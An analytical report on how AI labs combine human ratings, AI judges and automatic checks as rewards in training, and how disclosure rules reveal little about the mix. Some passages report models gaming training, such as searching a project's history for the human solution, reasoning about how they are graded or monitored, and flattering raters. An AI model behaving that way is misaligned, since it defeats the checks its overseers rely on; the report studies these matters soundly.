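In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2 still listed information from "our users or human trainers and researchers" among the training data. The corresponding passage in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) mentions only "diverse datasets". The card says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning but does not specify where the rewards come from.

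A second document shows that people were involved in training even though the phrase was missing. The day before the card came out, OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by the European Union. It lists human-generated text, interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, and data that OpenAI and its vendors created. Experienced professionals helped make examples of real-world knowledge work. OpenAI also reports synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialized models of its own and of other companies, for purposes that include instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety.

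The form covers training content but doesn't separate examples that the model imitates from data used to compute rewards, so the professionals might have written model answers, tasks, rubrics or comparisons. Its size figures don't help either, because OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and most of that total is pretraining data. If a lab bought 300,000 human comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.003% of 10 trillion, but a dataset that small could still have determined the tone of every answer.

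Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" and writes that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. Cheating has to be detected before it can be penalized, and a simple test often can't detect it in work that spans many steps. An AI monitor could plausibly do so, since OpenAI uses one, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for related behavior in its evaluations. This is an inference, because the card does not identify the grader used in training.

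OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought, which is consistent with the way deliberative alignment hides the reasoning from the judge. The final answers and actions did receive grades. OpenAI measured how often Astra reasons during training about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and found a slight increase as training went on, with differences between datasets. The card doesn't break those datasets down by type of grader, so researchers can't tell from it whether the model thinks more about human-trained reward models, AI judges or tests.

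The card also describes GPT-Red, an automated agent that attacks the model during training to teach it to resist malicious instructions. Such an attacker supplies the prompts, but the reward for resisting them could come from any source, including a simple check of whether the model leaked a password. Its use therefore does not by itself show that the model was trained on AI feedback.

In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI reports 34 serious misbehavior flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a general reluctance to publish numbers probably isn't why the proportions are missing. A company that logs its models this closely could probably count how many rollouts each grader scored. The wording discussed here dates from September, and OpenAI has since published a newer card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17.

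### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind and xAI have both named all three sources of reward. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google's Gemini team wrote that it had put more computing power into reinforcement learning, with a focus on verifiable rewards and on "generative" rewards, which come from a model that writes out its assessment. The report says that safety training combined reward models built on human preference data with "critics", models that grade answers against rubrics. It is more specific than Anthropic's 2026 cards because it links two of the sources to safety training, but it does not give the balance between them.

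xAI's model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and model grading together in one sentence about its reinforcement learning. Three months later, in its announcement of Grok 4.1, xAI wrote that it had used advanced reasoning models as reward models to improve the model's style, personality and helpfulness. These are matters of taste, the part of training where human comparisons have been the standard method. The announcement is therefore good evidence that an AI judge can take on this work in a commercial model. It leaves open whether people's comparisons trained or checked the judge.

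Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but gave only an outline of the training. The announcement describes light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then direct preference optimization. The last step needs pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and Meta did not say whether people or models marked them. It did say that it removed more than half of its fine-tuning data because Llama models, used as judges, had labeled those examples as easy. Judges used this way score no rollouts, so their scoring share is zero, but their labels determined which examples Meta kept for fine-tuning.

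All four documents are from 2025, and the labs have since replaced the models they describe.

### Drawing inferences from lists and omissions

A lab that uses automatic checks for 90% of its rollouts and splits the rest between AI judges and a human-trained reward model could truthfully publish xAI's sentence. So could a lab that uses the human-trained model for 90% and splits the rest between the other two. If both labs are equally likely to publish the same list, it provides no evidence about which of the two mixes xAI uses. If the list is honest, it does rule out a mix with no human feedback at all.

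An omission works similarly, except that it can carry a little information. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a lab trains on human comparisons. Labs that do so leave them out of a card 80% of the time, say, and labs that don't always leave them out. After seeing a card that does not mention them, the reader should be:

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) = 88% confident

The 80% figure is invented, but the Anthropic and OpenAI cards from September 2026 suggest that such omissions are common. Each card leaves human feedback out of its account of training, but another passage or document from the same company shows that people still work on the models. Omitting a source would be much stronger evidence that a lab didn't use it if labs had to list every source they used.

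Labs have ordinary reasons to keep these passages short. They want to protect their preference data, and they may not want to publish details about the graders that could help people manipulate the model. Unlike a description of aims, a description of methods also needs checking at each release.

The table lists what each lab has named, in order of date within each lab. "Mix" means the balance between sources of reward.

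| Lab and document | Sources named | Numbers on the mix | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Constitutional AI* | Human comparisons for helpfulness, AI comparisons for harmlessness | About 135,000 and 183,000 labels | December 2022 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 card | Human feedback, constitutional AI, character training | None | May 2025 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | None in the training section; "preference selection" by crowd workers in the next | None | September 2026 |
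| Anthropic, Claude 5.5 summaries | An automated grader for code, mentioned in a test of honesty | None | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, second post on GPT-4o | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, plus an unidentified primary signal | None | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Grading during reinforcement learning, with no grader identified | None | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 report | Human-trained reward models, AI critics, verifiable rewards | None | 2025 |
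| xAI, Grok 4 card | Human feedback, verifiable rewards, model grading | None | August 2025 |
| Meta, Llama 4 announcement | Reinforcement learning and preference pairs, with no labeler identified | None | April 2025 |

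## Reward recipes published in technical reports

Some developers publish long technical reports that explain how they computed rewards for each task. The recipes vary widely. Two reports from 2026 differ on whether to train a reward model on human comparisons, and the number of human labels differed greatly among older reports.

In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta said it had collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons. A year later, in the Llama 3 report, it gave a breakdown but no total. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English conversation, and the rest covered coding, reasoning, tool use and other languages. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to pick the best of several sampled answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It then ran direct preference optimization, mostly on the newest comparisons.

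NVIDIA bought far fewer labels for Nemotron-4 340B, released the same summer as Llama 3. It used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference tuning. More than 98% of the alignment data was synthetic. But in many synthetic pairs, the reward model, which was trained on human ratings, chose the better answer. Human judgments therefore affected much more of the data than the 2% that people produced.

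By late 2025, some preference pairs were labeled without a human or AI judge. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a much smaller one and marked the larger model's answers as better.

### Microsoft's human-trained reward model

Microsoft AI built MAI-Thinking-1 from three specialist models: one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Human preferences enter the rewards mainly through the helpfulness and safety specialist, whose reward model was trained only on human preference data from annotators at several vendors.

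This reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with several candidate answers and writes a score from 1 to 5 for each, rather than using the Bradley-Terry formula. The first score is the most reliable because each later score comes after the model's own earlier ones. Microsoft AI therefore runs the model once per answer, rotating the order so that each answer comes first in one run. Each answer's reward is the probability the model assigns to a score of 5 when that answer is listed first.

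With this reward, an explanation that has a better chance of a top score can beat one with a higher average. Suppose the reward model predicts that one explanation of opportunity cost has a 40% chance of scoring 5 and a 60% chance of scoring 2, for an average of 3.2, while another has a 10% chance of scoring 5 and a 90% chance of scoring 4, for an average of 4.1. The reward is the probability of a 5, so the first explanation earns 0.40 and the second only 0.10. Microsoft AI found this version more stable in training than the alternatives it considered. Two reward models trained on identical human scores can therefore encourage different behavior, depending on how the developer turns scores into rewards, which matters for research on rater exploitation.

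Microsoft AI doesn't say in its account of the reward model how many human judgments it bought. It is much freer with other counts:

- more than 5 million problems for the science and mathematics training
- 160,000 competitive programming problems
- 265,617 software engineering tasks that survived its checks
- more than 130,000 synthetic tasks for tool use

Programs grade most of these tasks, though AI judges also compare some final answers with known ones and assess how well an agent went about its work. An AI monitor flagged suspicious attempts at the software tasks, and staff reviewed the flagged examples by hand. They found, for instance, that models searched a project's version history for the human solution, so the team deleted all history after the task's starting point.

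For helpfulness and safety, AI judges supplement the reward model, usually following a rubric. Microsoft AI says it uses them for speed, because staff can change a judge's instructions without waiting for new human labels and a retrained reward model.

### How Microsoft combines the signals

Because the reward model, the judges and the automatic checks produce scores on different scales, Microsoft AI uses tie-breaking for some prompts and gating for others instead of relying on a simple sum.

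For prompts that test whether the model follows instructions, programs check constraints such as "use fewer than 10 words", and an AI judge gives a yes or no on each of the other constraints. The human-trained reward model scores general quality, but its score counts only as a tie-breaker, when every answer in the group scores the same on following the instructions.

Such ties may be rare. Groups typically contain 128 attempts, and if each attempt has a 99% chance of meeting every constraint, all 128 succeed only 28% of the time. Microsoft AI also typically discards groups in which more than 80% of attempts pass. If passing means meeting every constraint, that filter would remove the groups in which all answers tie for full marks. Unless the helpfulness training used other settings, the human-trained model's scores probably determined the outcome in very few of these groups, even though the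 model may have scored every answer.

The reward is gated on safety, so if a safety judge finds that an answer breaks policy, the answer gets the minimum reward regardless of its quality. Otherwise, its reward is a weighted mixture of the safety judges' scores, the reward model's score and sometimes other AI judgments.

A weighted average alone could score a dangerous answer above a refusal. In an invented example, quality has a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. A fluent answer to a dangerous request scores 0.9 for quality and 0 for safety, for an average of 0.63. A polite refusal scores 0.4 for quality and 1 for safety, for an average of 0.58.

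| Answer | Weighted average | With a safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but dangerous | 0.63 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The average favors the dangerous answer, and the gate reverses the order.

In Microsoft AI's audit of training rollouts, 87.8% of the answers that broke policy still received a reward model score of 3 or more. The reward model, which was trained on human ratings, therefore could not enforce the safety policy alone, and the gate lets an AI judge overrule it completely. The audit doesn't establish that human raters liked harmful answers. They may have been judging general quality, with safety left to others. The reward model may also have scored compliant answers higher on average, but there is no matching figure for those answers.

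In other cases, a reward model trained on human preferences corrects the AI judges. Microsoft AI found that AI feedback rubrics tended to push the model toward longer, more heavily styled answers. It countered this with the reward model and an automatic penalty for answers outside the normal range of lengths for their context. In the GPT-4o episode, by contrast, users' ratings had encouraged unwanted behavior that another signal restrained. Neither human nor AI feedback is therefore reliably safer.

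The AI judges for style give 0 points for major problems, 1 for minor problems and 2 for none. Microsoft AI found that this coarse scale worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt, and was harder for models to game.

### Merging the three specialists

To combine its specialist models, Microsoft AI trained a single model to imitate their reasoning and answers. Helpfulness and safety data made up 33% of the training samples but only 2% of the tokens, while mathematics, science and coding made up 56% of the samples and 89% of the tokens. The average mathematics, science or coding sample was therefore about 26 times as long as the average helpfulness or safety sample.

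This stage is supervised fine-tuning, so neither percentage is a share of reward. The human comparisons still affect it indirectly, because they helped shape the specialist whose answers the merged model imitates. AI judges and other automatic filters also screened that specialist's answers before the merged model was trained on them.

The final stage of reinforcement learning is short and based on the helpfulness and safety recipe, with a small proportion of technical problems mixed in. The last rewards MAI-Thinking-1 received therefore probably came mostly from the mixture that includes the human-trained reward model. That reward model would look marginal in a count of problems or tokens across all of training, even though it helped set the final style and the balance between helping and refusing.

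### DeepSeek's model as its own judge

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, like Microsoft, first trains specialists, each in a field such as mathematics, coding, agent work or instruction following. Rules and test cases supply the reward where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaces the conventional reward model with a generative one, which reasons about an answer before scoring it.

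DeepSeek uses the model it is training as the judge. For the opportunity cost prompt, the model would write an explanation, then use a rubric to reason about it and give it a score. That score would be the reward for writing the explanation. DeepSeek also trains the judging with reinforcement learning, so the model learns both roles together.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this works with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can use its own reasoning to generalize from them. The passage does not specify the size of that set, whether people compared answers, scored them or did something else, or what standard DeepSeek used to reward good judging. The share of human labels could be very small but is not zero, and every verdict may depend on them to some degree.

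DeepSeek reports that the combined model scores answers robustly. This is plausible, since a model that can solve a hard problem is better placed to spot a flawed solution. However, a model that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy may write confidently and then score its own answers highly, an error that a separate judge would be more likely to catch. The passage includes no experiment comparing the self-judging model with a reward model trained on many human comparisons, so it is good evidence that DeepSeek made the change but weaker evidence that the change did no harm.

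Moonshot AI had used a similar method a year earlier. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot first trained it to judge on a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge on problems with checkable answers, hoping the improvement would carry over to subjective questions. The company's data team wrote some of the rubrics, and the preference data may also reflect human judgment. Other rubrics are meant to stop the model from gaming its own judge.

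### Distillation without a reward

The final stage of DeepSeek's recipe makes it harder to define what share of the feedback comes from humans or AI. DeepSeek used to end training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which one student model learns to imitate more than ten specialist teacher models.

The student writes an answer to a prompt. At each token of that answer, a teacher for that kind of task supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would use text that the teacher wrote. Here the student gets guidance on its own text, including its own mistakes. The quantity to reduce is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

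divergence = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over every token that could come next. Suppose a student is about to answer the economics prompt and gives a 50% probability each to starting with "Certainly" and with "The". A teacher that dislikes padding gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.51

The divergence falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. DeepSeek uses a weighted sum of the divergences from all its teachers. The formula includes no score for the quality of the answer.

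NVIDIA uses nearly the same method but describes it differently. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), more than ten teachers also guide one student, and the report calls their guidance "dense reward signals". NVIDIA looks only at the token the student actually wrote and uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

signal = ln(p_teacher) − ln(p_student)

In the example, a student that writes "Certainly" receives −1.61, and one that writes "The" receives +0.59. The two words are equally likely, so the average signal is −0.51, the negative of the divergence. DeepSeek avoids this shortcut because single-token signals are noisy and often make training unstable.

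NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's distillation stages both train a student to match teachers in almost the same way. They differ mostly in engineering, but that difference would change a count of feedback sources. A log of scored rollouts could show 100% AI feedback for NVIDIA's stage and none for DeepSeek's.

One way to keep a meaningful share is to trace it back through the teachers. Let v_i be the fraction of the distillation that comes from teacher i, and let h_i be the influence share of human-trained rewards in that teacher's own training:

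inherited human share ≈ Σ v_i h_i

Suppose human-trained rewards account for half the influence on a helpfulness teacher and none of the influence on the other teachers. If the helpfulness teacher handles 33% of the prompts but 2% of the tokens, as in Microsoft's supervised mixture, human-trained rewards account for about 17% of the influence on the student when weighted by prompts and 1% when weighted by tokens. Both figures are imprecise because a teacher has more effect where the student disagrees with it, and because the formula ignores human labels used to tune an AI judge.

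The inherited share is also a poor guide to any specific habit. The helpfulness specialist may be the only teacher for ordinary conversation. If it has learned to flatter raters, the student will learn to flatter in the same situations, even without a rater or reward model. But a student that only matches its teachers has little incentive to find new ways to fool a grader, because no grader scores its answers at this stage. An experiment on rater exploitation would therefore apply more directly to how DeepSeek trained its specialists than to how it trained the final model.

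Training specialist models and distilling them into one became common in 2026. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five coding specialists combined through on-policy distillation. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained a teacher for each field at each of three effort levels, then distilled all nine into the released model. If only the general teachers learned from judgments of taste, those judgments would reach the released model through three of its nine teachers.

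### Sources of reward by type of task

The table compares the three recipes that explain how they reward open-ended answers.

| Type of task | Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | *DeepSeek-V4* | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Match with a known answer, by program or AI judge | Rules where a program can check | Match with known answers |
| Coding | Tests, plus AI feedback on how agents work | Test cases | Tests |
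| Following instructions | Programs and an AI judge first, human-trained reward model for ties | Rules where possible, otherwise probably self-judging | Programs, an AI judge, and a check for false claims of compliance |
| Open-ended answers and style | Human-trained reward model and AI judges | The model judges itself with rubrics | The model compares its own answers using rubrics |
| Factual accuracy | AI judge with reference answers | Not specified | A judge trained to spot unsupported claims |
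| Safety | AI judge as a gate, then human-trained reward model and AI judges | Not specified | AI judge with a rubric |

The three recipes are most alike for mathematics and coding, where a known answer or a test usually exists. They differ on open-ended answers, for which only Microsoft's recipe uses a separate reward model trained on human preferences. AI judges appear in most rows, including some that people would normally classify as automatic checks. Microsoft's recipe may use an AI judge even for a mathematics answer, because two correct answers can look different.

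Z.ai's report on GLM-5, also from 2026, describes combining rules, trained reward models and generative judges for general tasks. It also describes using human-written answers as examples of good style, a human contribution that a count of preference labels would not include.

The name of a training stage doesn't reliably show who or what supplies the reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) both describe a separate stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a report on a smaller model for local use, describes a stage with the same name in which the generative reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra supplies the verdicts. The word "human" in that stage's name can refer at most to the people whose preferences shaped the reward model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a stage named for verifiable rewards also covers chat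 and safety. Programs alone can't grade ordinary conversation, so that stage probably includes some kind of model grader too.

### What open recipes suggest about closed labs

Closed labs face the same technical problems, and Google DeepMind and xAI named human feedback, model graders and verifiable rewards in their 2025 documents. The leading closed labs therefore probably reward most coding and mathematics with automatic checks and use AI judges for much of the rest.

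The proportions are much harder to infer. Microsoft and DeepSeek had the same problem with open-ended answers at about the same time. Microsoft bought human preference data from several vendors, while DeepSeek used a minimal set of annotations and let the model judge itself. Since these two companies solved the same problem differently, an outsider can't infer from the problem which solution Anthropic or OpenAI uses.

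Money probably explains some of the variation. At $5 each, a million human comparisons would cost $5 million, which is a large sum for a nonprofit but a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. A rich lab can afford to keep human raters even if they improve the model only slightly. Access to users matters too. Microsoft AI takes some of its training prompts from logs of its consumer Copilot, and OpenAI has put users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly into its rewards. A developer that mainly releases weights for others to run sees much less of how people respond.

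Many open developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA took reasoning examples from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and refreshed its chat data with answers from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. Any human feedback that shaped those models can pass into NVIDIA's, but NVIDIA has no way to count it. If such a recipe includes few human labels, another company may have paid for them earlier. Microsoft AI avoided training on other companies' models, which may be one reason it needed its own human preference data. A closed lab with the strongest model may also need its own, because it has no better outside model to copy.

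Open reports may also understate how much human feedback closed labs use, because the labs that publish are not a random sample. Consider a hypothetical group of 20 labs, half of which depend heavily on human raters. If 2 of those 10 publish a recipe and 6 of the other 10 do, heavy use of raters would appear in 2 of 8 reports, or 25%, when the true figure is 50%. A bias in this direction is plausible because labs that have paid for a large human dataset have more to lose by describing it.

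The published recipes also tend to describe models somewhat behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months, and *Kimi K3* places its model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The pace of change matters more than this gap. DeepSeek replaced its whole final training stage between V3.2 and V4, so even an accurate account of a closed lab's recipe could be out of date within a year.

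Microsoft's recipe is probably the closest published parallel to those of leading closed labs, because Microsoft has a large budget, several data vendors and a consumer product. It makes it quite plausible that such labs still use human-trained reward models. But the recipe is for one company's first reasoning model, and readers can't calculate from its reward design how much of the reward came from people.

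## Transparency scores and disclosure laws

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities also ask AI companies a standard set of questions for an annual scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. California and the European Union require companies to disclose some of this information by law. These efforts have confirmed that at least two leading labs, Anthropic and Google, use human preference data. They haven't revealed how much, because none of them requires a company to publish its ratio of human to AI feedback.

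### What the 2025 index measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and raised the standard for several of them. Companies also cooperated less. The project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power it used for training.

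The index came out in December 2025, and the team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. Its scores therefore apply to models the labs have since replaced.

Five of the indicators cover data that people or models created for training. For each one, a company has to describe its five largest sources by volume. A source can be an in-house team, a vendor such as Scale AI or, for synthetic data, a model. The scores in the table come from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, *Google Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

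| Indicator | What earns the point | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human-generated data sources | Identifying the teams or vendors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions for data generation | The instructions given to each source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data laborer practices | Pay, main countries and labor protections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic data sources | Identifying the models that generated the data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
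| Synthetic data purpose | The main purpose of each source's data | 0 | 1 | 0 |

xAI and Midjourney presumably got zeros on all five as well, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that they shared no information about the data used to build their models.

### What a zero or a full mark can hide

A company scores zero on these indicators when its answer lacks the required detail, so a company that used human data can still score zero, as Anthropic's case shows.

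Anthropic did not submit its own report in 2025, so the index team prepared the initial one. Anthropic said it uses internal teams and various outside vendors for human-generated data, and that further details are proprietary. It refused to identify its synthetic data sources or their purposes, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property.

The other two zeros were closer calls. Anthropic had published instructions for raters in older research on human feedback, but the scorers gave no credit because they couldn't tell whether it still used them. It had also described protections for its workers, but not their pay. (A company can earn the labor point by stating that it doesn't know its workers' conditions, so an admission of ignorance would have scored higher than Anthropic's partial answer.)

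Among other evidence for these two indicators, the scorers considered the system card passage about crowd workers who do "preference selection." Anthropic had therefore confirmed that people compare its models' answers, even though it scored zero on human data. By contrast, several companies made clear in the 2024 edition that they did not use human labor to create training data.

OpenAI wrote "Not disclosed" for all five indicators and gave no reason. Google earned its two points by naming the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families as sources of synthetic data and explaining what the data were for. In reward model training, Google uses prompts produced by models interacting with each other, then generates a representative sample of answers to them. Google does not say whether a person or a model chooses the better answer, which is the most important detail here, but it still got full marks for synthetic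 data purpose.

A lab could score five points out of five without revealing its feedback mix. The invented lab that bought 200,000 human comparisons and had a model label 2,000,000 pairs could identify its annotation team and its vendor, publish their instructions and pay, name the judge model, and state that the judge labels preference pairs. A lab with the two numbers reversed could give the same answers, even though people made 91% of its labels and only 9% of the first lab's. Ranking sources by volume doesn't reveal the mix, because companies rank human and synthetic sources in separate lists.

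A company earns the index's point for language composition only if it reports the share of each major language to two significant figures. Wan and colleagues could have set a similar standard for preference labels.

### California's training data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation on their websites about the data used to train generative AI systems released since 2022. The law calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, the types and number of data points, and when the developer collected them.

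A developer has to state whether it used synthetic data generation, but explaining why is optional. The statute defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A generated conversation fits that definition much better than an AI judge's verdict or a reward score does, so a lab could plausibly leave AI feedback out of its answer.

The law doesn't list human annotation as a separate item. But it counts fine-tuning as training and requires developers to describe the types of labels in labeled datasets, so it should cover a set of human comparisons. Read strictly, it might even require a rough count of those comparisons, because developers must give the number of data points in their datasets. However, it allows general ranges and doesn't clearly require a separate figure for each dataset.

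The first filings contained little detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic documents as broad and generalized. xAI also filed a disclosure, but sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's filing is Johnston's article *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston ran the filing through Pangram, an AI text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. The PDF's title still included the word "DRAFT."

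Johnston's more serious complaint is that the filing doesn't meet the law's minimum requirements. It refers readers to system cards for the dates of data collection, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. The filing also says the data "may include" aggregate consumer information to the extent the sources contain it, which would be true of almost any dataset.

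For the number of data points, Anthropic wrote that its models train on datasets with "billions of tokens." Johnston considers this too low by four to six orders of magnitude. Anthropic later reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its EU form for Claude Opus 5, which supports at least the lower end of that estimate. Johnston concedes that Anthropic's filing is longer and in many ways more detailed than OpenAI's and xAI's. The article contains no reply from Anthropic.

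Anthropic's filing lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. The use of AI to write the filing could weaken this list as evidence. When Johnston asked Claude to write a vague filing for a hypothetical lab, some phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. "Human preference data" might therefore be a model's description of normal industry practice rather than Anthropic's own. Still, Anthropic published the list as a legal disclosure, and it agrees with the system card's reference to preference selection. The list is reasonable evidence that Anthropic trained on some human comparisons, but not that they made up a large share of the feedback.

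### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it for another year. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can now reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

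The template requires more detail about synthetic data than California's law does. A provider must state whether it used such data, in which formats, and which models generated it, but not how much it used. The form has no field for human annotation, although Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the template covers all stages from pretraining to post-training alignment. Preference data therefore belongs somewhere in the summary, but the labs have either put it in different places or not mentioned it.

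The table covers Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Entered EU market | Summary dated | Relevant content | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro family | November 2025 | July 2, 2026 | "Reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data" | Other characteristics |
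| Claude Opus 5 | July 23, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | "Prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" | Types of content |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | July 30, 2026 | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, with no mention of preferences or rewards | Other sources |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | Same as for GPT-5.2 | Other sources |

Google's disclosure is the clearest confirmation of human feedback. But it covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it wouldn't show whether the mix of human and AI feedback changed from one model to the next. Google also lists human-preference data separately from reinforcement learning data without explaining the difference.

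Anthropic's form connects preference data to reinforcement learning, unlike its California filing as Johnston describes it. But the form doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. Under other sources, Anthropic lists only physical texts it acquired and doesn't mention paid annotators. It also states that training may use chats that users rated with a thumbs button, but not whether the ratings themselves affect rewards.

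OpenAI's two summaries are almost word for word the same. They show that OpenAI switched to newer models for generating synthetic data, but they list the same possible uses for that data. If OpenAI had replaced half its human raters with AI judges between the two models, the summaries might not have shown it.

The dates suggest that the threat of enforcement prompted companies to publish the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who developed a method for grading the summaries, found that more than six months after the template came out, no major provider had published one. That March, a Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suggested that companies were exploiting the Commission's lack of enforcement powers. The Google and GPT-5.2 summaries appeared in the month before those powers began, more than seven months after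 the models were released.

Enforcement has had less effect on the content of the summaries. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but lacked it. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not list the models that generated its synthetic data.

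These grades don't show how much a company has revealed about its rewards. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both measures, although DeepSeek's technical report explains its reward methods in some detail. None of the three closed labs has published anything that specific about its current models.

### The documentation that regulators can see

The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, which is not public. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for recording it. Providers must give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets it contains. Businesses that build on a model receive a smaller set of information.

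This form reveals much more about the feedback mix than the public summary does. It covers the stages and methods of training, what the provider designed the model to optimize for, the amount of data, the methods and resources used to annotate data, and the models used to generate synthetic data. A full answer would describe reinforcement learning from human feedback if the company used it, and probably AI judges too. But the form has no line for the ratio of human to AI labels or for the fraction of rollouts that each kind of grader scored, so a company could complete it accurately without calculating either figure.

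The AI Office can ask follow-up questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also investigating compliance with the rules on public summaries. Regulators could therefore learn a leading lab's mix of human and AI feedback while outside researchers still could not.

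### The arguments over secrecy

Anthropic's case for secrecy is mostly commercial, and it has some merit. Suppose a lab found that it could replace most human comparisons with AI labels without making its model worse. If it published the ratio, competitors would learn that the substitution works, which might save them months of experiments. The European Commission accepts this kind of concern. Its *General FAQ* explains that the template requires different levels of detail for different data sources to protect trade secrets.

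Google told the index team that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers a "roadmap" to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the data. This security concern is a good reason not to name a labeling vendor, since an attacker who knew the name could apply for work there and submit corrupted comparisons. It's a much weaker reason to withhold the ratio of human to AI feedback. An attacker who learned that people made 30% of a lab's preference labels might be able to judge whether raters are worth targeting, but wouldn't learn who they are or how to reach them.

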